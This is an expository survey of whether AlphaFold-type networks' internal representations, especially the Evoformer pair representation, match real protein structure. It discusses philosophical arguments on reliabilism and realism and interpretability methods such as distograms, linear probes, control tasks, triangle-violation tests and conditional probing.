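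Suppose a machine builds a stepped wall with n bricks in the bottom row and one fewer in each row above, up to a single brick at the top. One calculator finds the number of bricks by adding the rows, so for n = 4 it computes 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10. A second calculator multiplies n by n + 1 and halves the result, which gives 4 × 5 / 2 = 10. The two agree for every n, so no check of their totals can distinguish them. Someone who opens the second calculator and reports that it multiplies and halves has described the calculator correctly, but would be wrong to infer that the machine builds a rectangle and then removes half of the bricks.

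The difference matters when the machine changes. If it leaves out the row of three, the total falls to 7. Deleting one addition from the first calculator gives the new answer, but the second has no step that corresponds to a row. A model that shares the phenomenon's structure can help predict what happens when the phenomenon changes, while a model that only matches its outputs may not.

Researchers might try to avoid the problem by allowing only models whose structure matches the phenomenon. Oh and Jin reply that this restriction is itself a claim about the phenomenon, which the researchers supply rather than learn from the model. The restriction also guarantees a match only at the level of detail it specifies. For example, AlphaFold2's designers supplied the idea that distances form triangles, but training determined how the network's 128 channels encode a distance.

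Oh and Jin accept that reliability is enough when people only want to predict. They object to claims about a phenomenon's causal or mechanistic organisation, which require the model and the phenomenon to share structure. They also allow that a faithful explanation of a reliable model can suggest hypotheses about mechanism, if established theory or new experiments support them. A biologist could therefore rely on a structure predicted by AlphaFold2 but could not cite the network's computations alone as evidence of how the protein folds.

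This argument is less damaging to Rowbottom and colleagues than it first appears. They claim that the Evoformer determines which residues are in contact. A contact is a feature of the folded protein rather than a step in the folding, so crystallographers can measure it. Comparing decoded contacts with a crystal structure provides the independent evidence about the protein that Oh and Jin say researchers lack when they have only a reliable model and a faithful explanation. Their argument does count against inferring accurate contacts from accurate coordinates alone, since a network with different intermediate results could produce the same coordinates.

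The two-model argument also shows only that a network can predict reliably without accurate internals, while the no miracles argument depends only on such networks being rare among successful ones. Oh and Jin, following Sullivan, say that machine learning models ordinarily track their targets through a different structure, but they give no figures. Without an estimate of how common such models are, the example of the two calculators does not refute the no miracles argument.

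### Finding hypotheses and justifying claims

*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) distinguishes two uses of opaque networks. Scientists can use a network to find hypotheses worth pursuing, or they can treat its outputs as findings that themselves need justification. Duede argues that opacity is harmless in the first use because the scientists justify the eventual claim by other means.

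One of his examples comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected that a knot's geometric properties were connected to an algebraic property called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They then measured how much each input mattered to its predictions and used the three that mattered most to formulate a conjecture. They revised the conjecture in response to counterexamples and then proved a theorem. The proof doesn't use the network, so it would be valid even if the network's internals were nonsense.

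Seismologists trained a network to predict where aftershocks follow an earthquake. It scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory. They compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found three, previously thought irrelevant, that accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. None of the three was among the network's inputs or outputs. Geophysicists could then judge a theory that included these quantities by the usual standards of their field.

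Duede's defence covers AlphaFold2 only if biologists treat its predicted structures as hypotheses. In a footnote, he gives protein folding as an example of the other use, in which the network's output is itself the finding and opacity makes it harder to justify. He also disagrees with Durán because he thinks past accuracy usually falls short of what scientific disciplines require, and nobody has yet established an alternative that doesn't appeal to the network's logic.

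### How scientists filter AlphaFold's outputs

In *From Hallucination to Reliability*, Rathkopf (2026) offers an alternative based on what happens to a prediction after the network generates it. His main case is AlphaFold 3, which generates coordinates by removing noise and sometimes produces a compact, plausible shape for a disordered region, a stretch of protein that has no stable shape. He argues that no change to the design will eliminate such errors, because the possible structures vastly outnumber the examples any training set could contain.

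DeepMind reduced the errors by adding predictions from an earlier model to the training data. That model drew disordered regions as extended loops, which discouraged AlphaFold 3 from folding them up. The system also generates several candidate structures and ranks them, partly using a confidence head, a part of the network trained to predict error. The ranking also penalizes overlapping atoms and favors structures that expose more of the protein to solvent, because disordered regions tend to be loose and exposed. Users receive the top candidate with a local pLDDT score, so they know which parts to treat with caution.

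Rathkopf concludes that philosophers should judge the reliability of the whole workflow instead of the network alone. DeepMind tested the filters on independent data and found that the ranking picked more accurate structures as the number of candidates grew, and that low pLDDT identified disordered regions in proteins outside the training set. The philosopher Ramón Alvarado had objected to computational reliabilism on the grounds that rigorous science requires knowing how and why a model fails, which opaque networks prevent. Rathkopf replies that it is enough to know the conditions under which errors occur and to have independent knowledge to catch them.

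This is probably the strongest case for trusting AlphaFold without examining its trunk, because it relies on safeguards that scientists actually use. But one of them, the confidence head, is part of the network and is not guaranteed to detect every error the trunk makes. AlphaFold2's confidence score, pLDDT, is an imperfect guide to the accuracy of its predictions. Rathkopf also accepts that the approach works only where scientists already know a good deal about the target. For example, DeepMind could reward exposed structures only because biologists already knew what disordered regions are like.

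### Zakharova's trilemma

Most biologists don't confirm AlphaFold's structures by experiment before using them, according to Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*. In drug discovery, for instance, they test the molecules they eventually design rather than the predicted protein. Zakharova asks whether the unconfirmed structures count as scientific knowledge, and presents three claims that she thinks cannot all be true:

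1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. Unconfirmed predictions are not scientific knowledge unless scientists can derive them in an appropriate way from theories, laws or mechanisms that are themselves scientific knowledge.
3. Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque, meaning that it cannot be something that no human knows or has any way of accessing.

The conflict arises because no human knows a general principle of protein folding. If AlphaFold's predictions are knowledge and knowledge requires a known principle, the principle must be somewhere in the network, where nobody can read it.

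Zakharova thinks computational reliabilism explains why scientists trust AlphaFold but doesn't resolve the conflict. Experts cannot validate a prediction when the data for it do not exist, and they have no theory of folding to check it against. She compares AlphaFold to a guru who is good at guessing which future discoveries will win Nobel Prizes. The guru's record might justify confidence in the guesses, but people would not call them scientific knowledge.

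She therefore keeps the first two claims and rejects the third. She relies on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who treats scientific knowledge as a product of science as a social institution. On his account, something is scientific knowledge if it can take the form of a proposition, science has ways of filtering it for truth, and it serves as an input to further research or action. Zakharova argues that AlphaFold's hidden principle can meet these conditions even if no human ever learns what it is.

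This resolution depends on the network's internals more than a reliabilist would like. Zakharova assumes that AlphaFold has learned some principle of folding, and she explicitly sets aside whether it is the real one or a set of shortcuts. But if knowledge has to be true, a false principle could not give the predictions the support that her second claim requires. Whether the principle is strongly opaque also depends on ongoing research. If researchers decoded how the trunk finds contacts, that part of what AlphaFold has learned would no longer be inaccessible to humans.

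### Beyond the tested cases

A realist can reply that a track record is evidence only about cases like those that people have tested. For AlphaFold, those cases are few. Zakharova reports that the Protein Data Bank held about 170,000 experimental structures in 2020, while AlphaFold had predicted structures for over 200 million proteins by 2024. Even if every experimental structure were of a different protein, the archive would cover fewer than one in a thousand of the proteins with predicted structures. Rathkopf himself says that past success supports future success only if the new conditions are similar in the ways that matter, and that judging this takes background knowledge. Knowing what the network relies on could help identify which similarities matter.

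Oh and Jin describe a real case that illustrates the realist's point. In 2021, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee studied networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays and did well on held-out images. They found that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of an image. These markers differed between positive and negative images because the images came from different sources. The researchers confirmed that the networks used the markers by swapping them between images and watching the predictions change. At new hospitals the networks lost about half of their performance, a drop that no one could have predicted from the original test scores alone.

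Oh and Jin add a harder, hypothetical version in which sick patients lie in a slightly different position from healthy ones at every hospital. A network that relies on position would pass every test on ordinary patients. To expose it, researchers would need a sick patient in a healthy patient's position, and would have to know enough about the disease to arrange such a case or edit an image to create one. Analysing the network's internals could reveal that it was relying on position, but researchers would still need medical knowledge to recognise this as a mistake. Radiologists have that knowledge, and structural biologists have comparable knowledge about contacts.

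The reliabilist can answer that deliberately unusual test cases are just better validation, and Durán already counts tests on unfamiliar data among his indicators. The realist's evidence also comes from a sample, so decoded contacts that are correct for 500 proteins may still be wrong for an unusual one. Internals are more informative about new cases when they show how the network obtained a contact, because a network that infers contacts from correlated mutations should fail on different proteins than one that relies on similar folds in its training data.

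### Where evidence can decide

Neither side can settle the dispute about the Evoformer by argument alone. Their disagreement does, however, lead to several questions that experiments on AlphaFold-type models can address:

- **Do the distances encoded in the pair representation match experimental structures?** A realist expects them to match closely whenever the prediction is good. A reliabilist can accept either result.
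- **Does the structure module use those distances?** If it does not, accurate distances in the trunk do not explain AlphaFold2's success.
- **Does the trunk infer contacts from the input or recall them from training?** The answer affects how far a good track record extends to unfamiliar proteins.
- **How often do models with accurate outputs have inaccurate internals?** The no miracles argument needs this to be rare, while Sullivan's position suggests that it is common, at least for models that predict from correlations.
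- **When the trunk is systematically wrong about contacts, does the final structure go wrong too?** Rowbottom and colleagues expect trouble. If later stages regularly corrected such errors, good structures would be much weaker evidence for an accurate Evoformer.

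## Reading distances and contacts out of the pair representation

To compare the pair representation with a real protein, researchers first have to turn its 128-number vectors into distances. AlphaFold2 has a built-in tool for this, the distogram head. Its designers also trained extra structure modules to see what structure each Evoformer block's output would lead to, and later researchers trained their own probes. All these methods recover a good deal of correct geometry, but most of the evidence comes from proteins that the models predict well.

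### The distogram head

The distogram is the easiest readout to obtain because every run of the network can produce it, but it covers only the final pair representation. Earlier blocks may arrange the same information differently, so applying the distogram head to their output could miss distances it contains.

The distogram gives probabilities instead of a single distance for each residue pair, so it can preserve information that the final structure loses. *Predicting the alternative conformation of a known protein structure* describes this for adenylate kinase, an enzyme that closes around the molecules it works on. AlphaFold2's default structure resembles the form with those molecules bound, but many residue pairs in the distogram have more than one likely distance, which suggests a second form. The paper's method uses these additional distances to predict that form.

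Suppose two residues are 10 Å apart in one form and 20 Å apart in the other, and the distogram puts half of the probability on each distance. The average, 15 Å, is wrong for both forms. Anyone who reduces the distogram to one number per pair would record an error, even though the trunk represented both distances correctly.

### Scoring a contact map

A 100-residue protein has 4,950 pairs of residues. If 150 of them are contacts, a program that predicts "no contact" for every pair is right about the other 4,800, so it is 97% accurate even though it identifies none of the contacts.

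Researchers therefore rank the pairs by their predicted probability of contact and calculate the precision among the top-ranked ones. The number of pairs they count usually depends on the protein's length, L. For this protein, precision at L covers the 100 top-ranked pairs, and precision at L/5 covers the top 20. If 73 of the top 100 are real contacts, precision at L is 0.73. Picking pairs at random would give about 0.03.

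This score doesn't penalise missed contacts. The 73 correct pairs are fewer than half of the 150 contacts, and they could all lie in one part of the protein. Including neighbours along the chain would also make the test too easy, so assessors usually leave out the closest pairs and score the rest in groups by separation. Long-range pairs are conventionally those at least 24 positions apart, and our protein has 2,926 of them. If only 60 of these were contacts, even a perfect map could not exceed a precision of 0.60 at L, which is one reason to report precision at L/5 as well.

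Ouyang-Zhang, Murugan and colleagues (2025) scored several trunks this way in *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations*. They had built Pairmixer, a simpler replacement for Boltz-1's trunk that keeps the triangle multiplications and drops attention. Its final structures were good, but the diffusion module, which generates coordinates, might have been correcting errors in the trunk's output. Scoring the distogram let them test the trunk by itself.

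Their test set contained 533 experimental structures with at most 40% sequence identity to the training data. They compared Pairmixer with a retrained Boltz-1 and with a transformer trunk, which refines one vector per residue and updates the pair vectors from these only at the end. The last column of the table gives the lDDT of the final structures from the largest version of each network, using the best of five attempts.

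| Trunk | Correct distance range | Long-range precision at L | Long-range precision at L/5 | Final lDDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltz-1 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Pairmixer | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Transformer | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.70 |

The first column of scores gives the share of pairs for which the most probable of the 64 distance ranges is correct. These scores probably overstate how accurately all three trunks represent distance. In AlphaFold2's distogram, the last range covers all distances beyond about 22 Å, and most pairs in a large protein are further apart than that. If Boltz-1 uses similar ranges, a trunk could score well by assigning most pairs to the last one. The precision figures are more informative. About four in five of the long-range contacts that Boltz-1's trunk predicts most confidently are present in the experimental structure, so the trunk contains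 a lot of correct information about proteins outside its training data.

The transformer's distogram is only slightly worse than the others, but its final structures are much worse. If all the scores come from networks of the same size, either the distogram scores miss errors that matter, or the diffusion module depends on something in the trunk's output besides distances. In any case, average distogram scores are a rough guide to how accurate the final structures will be.

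### A structure module for every block

To see how a structure develops inside the Evoformer, Jumper and colleagues froze the trained network and trained a separate structure module on the output of each of the 48 blocks. With recycling, this gives 192 intermediate structures for each protein. They scored these with the global distance test (GDT), which superimposes the predicted and experimental structures and averages the fractions of residues within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their experimental positions.

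After the first few blocks, the structures improved smoothly and then leveled off. For example, LmrP is a 408-residue protein with two domains (parts of the chain that fold separately). The network got both domains right within the first few blocks but took longer to pack them together correctly. ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, was much harder. Its helices and strands changed places several times, and the network needed nearly its full depth to reach a good structure.

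These scores compare the trunk with experiment, so they give evidence about whether its information is correct as well as present. But Jumper and colleagues show trajectories for only a few CASP14 proteins, and the two they plot both end in good structures.

A structure module trained on the tenth block also has its own attention steps, so it could do some of the work that later blocks normally do. It can use the single representation and, after the first pass, recycled distances as well. A good structure from an early block therefore shows that a capable network can build the fold from the information available at that point, but not that the vector for residues 12 and 90 contains the distance between them.

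### Distance probes at every layer of OpenFold

Khire and colleagues ran a stricter test of that, using probes that take only one pair of residues at a time as input. They ran OpenFold without recycling, so the data passed through its 48 layers (numbered 0 to 47) only once. Turning recycling off may not reduce accuracy much. When Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues did so for Boltz-1, its lDDT fell only from 0.78 to 0.75.

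The sample began with 154 proteins from CAMEO, which tests prediction servers on newly released structures, and 400 from ECOD, which classifies protein domains by ancestry. Two were excluded because their residue counts did not match, leaving 552. For residues i and j, a probe takes the vectors for (i, j) and (j, i), 256 numbers in all, and predicts the distance between the residues' alpha carbons in OpenFold's final structure. The distogram uses beta carbons instead.

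Khire and colleagues trained four kinds of probe:

- a shared linear probe, with one set of weights for every protein, which can succeed only if the network encodes distance in much the same way in all of them;
- a linear probe fitted to each protein separately, using four fifths of its pairs, and tested on the remaining fifth;
- a gated linear probe, with separate weights for six ranges of separation along the chain;
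- XGBoost, a method that adds up hundreds of small decision trees and can therefore pick up nonlinear relationships.

Apart from the per-protein probe, they always tested on proteins that the probe had not seen in training. They measured success by R², which for a single protein is

R² = 1 − Σ(d_ij − d̂_ij)² / Σ(d_ij − d̄)²,

where d_ij is the distance in OpenFold's structure, d̂_ij is the probe's estimate and d̄ is the protein's average distance. A probe that always answers with the average distance gets 0, and a perfect one gets 1. They then averaged over proteins, so that long proteins, which have many more pairs, did not dominate.

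For the shared linear probe, R² rises from 0.50 at layer 0 to 0.83 at layer 18, barely changes through layer 33 (0.84), then climbs to 0.93 at layer 47. The per-protein probe and XGBoost show the same three phases at about the same layers, so the pattern is not specific to one probe. The shared probe's success also indicates that OpenFold encodes distance in largely the same way across proteins.

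Some of the initial 0.50 probably requires no information about the fold, because the pair representation contains separation along the chain from the start, and that separation is a rough guide to distance. Control tasks, which train the same probe on meaningless targets, help show how much the probe can achieve by itself.

An R² of 0.93 leaves a typical error of √0.07, or about 0.26, times the standard deviation of the distances. If that standard deviation is 10 Å in a protein, the typical error is about 2.6 Å, compared with 7.1 Å at layer 0. This would be a large error for a pair near the 8 Å cutoff, though close pairs may have smaller errors than distant ones.

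Khire and colleagues therefore measured the average error separately for pairs at different distances. Between layers 1 and 20, the error fell at every distance. Between layers 20 and 30, it rose for pairs 5 to 10 Å apart with all four probes, and for pairs less than 5 Å apart with three of them. After layer 30, it fell at every distance again. So the pairs that matter most for a contact map became harder to read for about ten layers in the middle of the network, a change that would not be visible in the nearly flat R².

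That seems to conflict with the smooth improvement that Jumper and colleagues saw in their intermediate structures. The two experiments used different networks and proteins, but their different readouts may also explain the discrepancy. Information about residues 12 and 90 could move into the vectors for other pairs, where a structure module could still use it but a probe that reads only one pair could not. Khire and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure how easily distances can be decoded from a pair's own vectors, and that a more expressive probe might recover more.

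Linear probes can also recover distances from other models. *Two Stages of Folding* (Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) trains a linear probe to predict alpha-carbon distances at each block of ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1, as a step towards altering the distances each network encodes.

### Rebuilding the shape

Khire and colleagues also used multidimensional scaling to turn the decoded distances into 3D shapes, which they compared with OpenFold's final structures. With all four probes, the average TM-score was above 0.4 in the earliest layers. It passed 0.5, the usual threshold for sharing a fold, by layer 9 and 0.7 by layer 18. The scores levelled off in the middle layers and rose again towards the end, much as R² did.

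The overall fold can thus be read out about a fifth of the way through the network. This agrees with what Jumper and colleagues found for LmrP, although their readout was far more powerful. Distances don't distinguish a shape from its mirror image, so Khire and colleagues tried both and kept whichever scored better. Their reconstructions therefore can't show whether the pair representation contains the protein's handedness.

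Multidimensional scaling also returns a three-dimensional shape for any set of distances, because it keeps only the three largest positive eigenvalues. Mutually inconsistent distances can therefore still produce a good shape. To check for this, Khire and colleagues measured what share of the positive eigenvalues' sum came from the top three, and how far the distances in the rebuilt shape were from the decoded ones. They also tested the triangle inequality directly.

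### Triangle violations

For every set of three residues, Khire and colleagues calculated how far the longest of the three decoded distances exceeded the sum of the other two. If the decoded sides are 5, 6 and 14 Å, the excess is 3 Å. If the longest side is no longer than the other two combined, the excess is zero. They divided each excess by the size of the same triangle in OpenFold's final structure and averaged the results over all triangles. A 100-residue protein has 161,700 of them.

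Violations rose to a peak between layers 6 and 10, fell to a low between layers 20 and 22, rose to a second peak between layers 30 and 34, and then declined. The distances thus became more consistent in two separate periods, whereas one might expect steady improvement because the triangle operations exist to help the network reconcile distances. XGBoost's distances showed the same pattern much more weakly, especially between layers 20 and 30, where violations rose only a little.

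The peaks and troughs are unlikely to be noise. Khire and colleagues required each one to stand out from the five layers on either side and corrected for the thousands of tests they ran. All 14 candidates passed. When they instead measured the share of triangles with any violation, regardless of its size, 10 of 13 candidates passed.

But few violations do not imply accurate distances. A probe that predicted 15 Å for every pair would never violate the triangle inequality, yet its predictions would contain no information about the protein. This may help explain why violations and R² both rise in the first layers, because vague estimates near the average seldom violate the inequality, while more specific ones can. From layer 25 to layer 30, however, violations rose while R² fell for every probe, so both consistency and accuracy got worse, at least as far as these probes can measure.

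### Comparison with randomised errors

Violations could also rise and fall only because the probe's errors get larger and smaller. Khire and colleagues tested this with two null models, which keep the sizes of the errors but remove any relationship between errors on different sides of a triangle. They sorted the pairs in each protein into ten bins by their distance in OpenFold's final structure. One null model replaces each error with a random draw from a normal distribution with its bin's mean and standard deviation. The other shuffles the actual errors within each bin.

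At every layer and with every probe, the real decoded distances broke the triangle inequality much less than those from either null model. For the shared linear probe, Khire and colleagues repeated the shuffling with finer bins, including some that also accounted for separation along the chain, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. The errors on the three sides of a triangle are therefore related in a way that tends to keep the triangle possible.

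That is evidence of geometric structure in the decoded distances, but it doesn't show that the triangle operations produced it. If a probe overestimates every distance from residue 12 by 3 Å, each triangle that includes residue 12 has two sides that are 3 Å too long and still satisfies the inequality. Shuffling moves those errors to unrelated pairs, where one overlong side can make a nearly flat triangle violate the inequality. Errors that belong to individual residues would produce this kind of gap even if the network never reconciled any distances.

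The null models' violations also rise and fall across the layers in much the same way as the real ones, even though randomising has removed any coordination between the errors. The two episodes of improvement could therefore come mostly from changes in the size of the errors. Khire and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether the trend reflects deliberate refinement of the geometry, and they leave identifying which components cause the reductions to future work. Violations fall at some of the layers where skipping Evoformer components did the most damage, but this overlap doesn't establish a cause.

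### Proteins that the model predicts badly

Khire and colleagues used OpenFold's own structures as the target and kept only good ones (TM-score above 0.7), so their results show that the pair representation agrees with OpenFold's output when that output is good.

Using the model's output as the target introduces little error into the study of contacts in such cases. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* compares AlphaFold's predictions with experimental models. In regions with a pLDDT above 70, the median discrepancy was only about 0.1 Å for atoms 4 to 8 Å apart. It grew to 0.7 Å for distant atoms, because predictions are often slightly distorted or have their domains in the wrong relative positions. Decoded contacts that match a confident prediction should therefore usually match the protein too. Long distances are less reliable, and the TM-score filter is fairly permissive. A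 100-residue prediction would still score 0.7 if every residue were about 2.4 Å out of place.

The filter is the more serious limitation. A sample of only successful predictions cannot show whether the pair representation is less accurate when the prediction fails. That comparison matters for the claim by Rowbottom and colleagues that systematic errors in the Evoformer would cause problems for the predictions. If a trunk's contacts were just as accurate for failed predictions as for good ones, their accuracy could not explain the difference.

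Some of AlphaFold's known failures can serve as test cases. *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* (2024) reports that AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold 3 both predict the human protein BCCIPβ accurately and with high confidence, but give its relative BCCIPα the same structure, although it folds differently. Including a protein that BCCIPα binds to did not change its predicted structure. Both systems also give DZZB, an ancestral protein, the fold of its close relative RIFT, which was probably in AlphaFold 3's training set.

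For BCCIPα, the informative residue pairs are those that touch in only one of the two folds. If the distogram gives high probability to the contacts of BCCIPβ, the trunk already contains the error. If it gives high probability to the real contacts of BCCIPα, the trunk has the right information but the structure module fails to use it.

No published study appears to have scored the distogram or the pair representation against experiment specifically on badly predicted proteins. Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues come closest, but they average their distogram scores over a test set that includes both good and poor predictions. They break down the accuracy of the final structures by protein length and number of related sequences. They also ran Boltz-1 on targets from CASP15, the 2022 contest, where its average lDDT was only 0.42, but they report no distogram scores for those targets. The trunk already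 produces a distogram for each target, so scoring these distograms against the experimental structures would need no new training.

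## What a successful probe does and does not show

A single linear map recovers most of OpenFold's final distances from its pair representation. The map is a probe, a second model with its own training, so some of its accuracy may come from that training rather than from what the Evoformer represents. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) reviews several years of such experiments on language models and notes that a probe's score depends on the network, the probe, and the data used to train each, while researchers usually want a conclusion about the network alone.

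Containing information is also different from representing something. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) follows a common philosophical usage in which a representation is an internal component whose function is to carry information about the outside world and so drive appropriate behaviour. By that standard, no probe can establish that the pair vectors represent distance, because a probe cannot test how the model uses them. A well-controlled probe can establish only that the module holds information about distance itself in an accessible form.

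### When the probe works out the answer

Suppose a researcher trains a large network as a probe to predict contacts from the MSA representation before the first Evoformer block. With enough data, the probe could learn to find correlated mutations and predict contacts well, even though the Evoformer has not yet processed the input. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) makes the general point that a sufficiently expressive probe can learn any task from a representation that preserves its input.

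Their remedy is to add a control task that the probe can only learn itself, not read from the model. They trained probes to name the part of speech of English words from the internal states of ELMo, a language model. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can succeed at this only by recognising words and memorising their tags. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control.

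A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on real tags, but the larger one could memorise more of the random tags. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely changed its accuracy on real tags, at 97.2%.

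As a control for memorisation in a distance probe, a researcher could draw a random distance for each combination of two amino-acid types and a separation along the chain, then assign it to every pair with that combination in every protein. With 400 ordered pairs of types and 32 separations, the probe would have 12,800 distances to memorise. The shared linear probe that Khire and colleagues used has 257 adjustable numbers. The control is much more important for their XGBoost probe, which sums the outputs of 700 trees with up to 64 end points each and can therefore store up to 44,800 values.

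*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks for looking nothing like language, since "love" can be a noun or a verb but gets one fixed tag in the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that would rank worst of those tested on selectivity, although other evidence pointed the opposite way. It questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. The same doubt applies to proteins, because if a pair vector preserves both amino-acid types, the control is easy for almost any probe. Low selectivity may then only mean that the types are easy to read.

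*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the number of bits needed to transmit the correct labels to someone who already has the representation. The count includes the bits needed to describe the probe, so each distance the probe memorises adds to the total.

An untrained network is another useful comparison. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy from a network with random weights, fed with ELMo's word vectors, compared with 96.6% from ELMo's second layer. An Evoformer with random weights would still transmit information about amino-acid types and separation along the chain. A probe's score on it would show how much of the trained network's result comes from the input and the architecture.

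### Correlates of distance

A probe for distance can also succeed by reading something that varies with distance, such as separation along the chain, which the pair vectors contain from the start. Alpha carbons next to each other in the chain are almost always 3.8 Å apart, so those three positions apart are almost never more than 11.4 Å from each other, whatever the fold.

In *Structure, Not Sequence*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested how well sequence separation alone predicts the distance between residues, using 60,000 residue pairs from 500 proteins. Separation explained only 3% of the variance in distance, compared with 67% for the pair vectors from ESMFold's last block. That is reassuring, but if they fitted a straight line, they probably underestimated how much separation explains, because distance in a compact protein rises with separation and then levels off.

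A stricter test holds separation fixed. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) has a suitable design, though it studies language models. Its probes predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when researchers transplant them. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by using position alone. One control therefore gives every state at the same position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes beat this second control. The protein version of the shuffle would exchange true distances among pairs with the same separation. A probe that uses only separation would score as well on the shuffled distances as on the real ones.

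Khire and colleagues fitted their gated probe separately to six ranges of separation, but this is not a control of this kind, because choosing the right range already provides the approximate separation. A control would have to score the probe within each range, against that range's average distance.

A control built on amino-acid types alone cannot show whether a probe relies on separation, so every suspected correlate needs its own control. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, is therefore too generous in treating high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

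Protein identity is an easily overlooked correlate of the property a probe is meant to detect. *When Does Structure Help?* (Chauhan, 2026) used linear probes to predict how much each residue moves in simulations of 268 proteins. The inputs were either states from ESM-2, the protein language model behind ESMFold, or vectors from the pair representation of AlphaFold2, run without an alignment. When residues from the same protein could appear in both the training and the test data, the correlation with the simulations was 0.67 for ESM-2 and about 0.60 for AlphaFold2. When each protein was confined to one set, the correlations fell to 0.41 and 0.44, reversing the ranking. Flexible proteins consist largely of flexible residues, so a probe that identifies the protein can predict a residue's movement well without using any information specific to that residue.

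Splitting the data by protein can still leave related proteins in both the training and test sets. Human and horse haemoglobin have nearly the same fold, so a probe trained on one could recognise the other and reuse the distances it had learned. Chauhan did not group proteins by ancestry and acknowledges that this could have inflated all the scores. Khire and colleagues tested their shared probes on unseen proteins, but balanced the groups by length, not family. Since 400 of their proteins come from a database that classifies domains by ancestry, it should be easy to repeat the test with each family kept within a single group.

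### Information that a probe misses

A failed probe is just as ambiguous, because the information may be stored somewhere the probe doesn't read. Suppose the pair representation stored distances only for pairs that include one of four reference residues, which do not all lie in one plane. In a 100-residue protein, that would be 390 of the 4,950 pairs. Those distances would determine the position of every residue, apart from reflection, and so every other distance. But a probe that reads only the vectors for the pair of residues 12 and 90 would not find the distance between them unless one of them was a reference residue.

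A linear probe can also miss information that is encoded nonlinearly. For example, two channels might have the same sign when a pair of residues is in contact and opposite signs when it is not, with each sign equally common. Neither channel alone then carries any information about contact, and no weighted sum of the two separates the cases, although a small decision tree separates them perfectly.

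Both examples are reasons to try a stronger probe, but that again raises the risk that the probe computes the distances itself. A probe for the distance between residues 12 and 90 that also reads the vectors for (12, k) and (90, k), where k is a third residue, could find distance information spread over several pairs. It could equally be doing the triangle reasoning that the Evoformer's own operations are meant to do.

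Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict which word in a sentence each word depends on. A simple bilinear probe scored 89.0% and one with a hidden layer scored 92.3%, but on random labels they scored 82.4% and 93.0%. The second probe's extra 3.3 points on the real task might reflect information that the simple probe missed, or just greater capacity. Belinkov reports that some researchers recommend the simplest probe, some the most powerful, and others considering the whole trade-off between accuracy and complexity.

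Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, explain why measuring information content alone cannot show what a module represents. An encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the readable version, but someone without the key can use only the readable version. Similarly, a probe with unlimited power would find a protein's contacts in AlphaFold2's input, before the first Evoformer block. The choice of probe is therefore a hypothesis about how the module encodes the information. A linear encoding is a natural hypothesis for the last Evoformer block, which feeds the distogram head, but a linear probe's low score in an earlier block is weak evidence that the distances are missing there.

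### Baselines built from the input

Asking what the module adds to its input reduces most of these difficulties. However, probing the input and the module separately and subtracting the scores can hide a real contribution. For example, if the module discards the easy contacts between neighbours and computes the difficult long-range ones, its probe might score below the input's probe.

Conditional probing avoids this. With B for the baseline, φ for the module's activations and Perf for a probe's score on new data, it computes

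Perf([B; φ]) − Perf([B; 0]),

where the brackets mean that the probe receives both sets of numbers together, and zeros take the place of φ in the second term. The module gets credit only for what it adds and loses nothing for what it leaves out. Using this method on RoBERTa, a language model, Hewitt and colleagues found that information about parts of speech lasted into deeper layers than earlier probes had suggested. What faded was mainly the part one could already get from the word itself.

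Chauhan compared how well features from ESM-2 and AlphaFold2 predict how tightly a protein binds a small molecule. ESM-2's features reached a correlation of 0.45, and AlphaFold2's best features reached 0.31. Chauhan calls the difference a negative information bonus. The comparison is a fair guide to choosing between the two models, but it does not show that AlphaFold2's features contain nothing that ESM-2's lack. Showing that would require giving a probe both sets of features.

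For a contact probe on the Evoformer, a good baseline would include the two amino-acid types, their separation in the sequence, any template distances, and the couplings from a Potts model fitted to the alignment. If the probe predicts contacts better from the Evoformer's activations than from all these baseline features together, the improvement would be hard to attribute to the input, as long as the probe can use both sets of features equally well.

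### Sparse autoencoders on ESMFold's trunk

Belinkov also points out that researchers have to decide in advance what to probe for. A sparse autoencoder learns, without being given a target, to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers then work out what the features respond to.

Liu and colleagues used the following version. For an activation vector x, after subtracting the average over the training data, they computed

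z = TopK(ReLU(x W_enc + b_enc)),  x̂ = z W_dec + b_dec.

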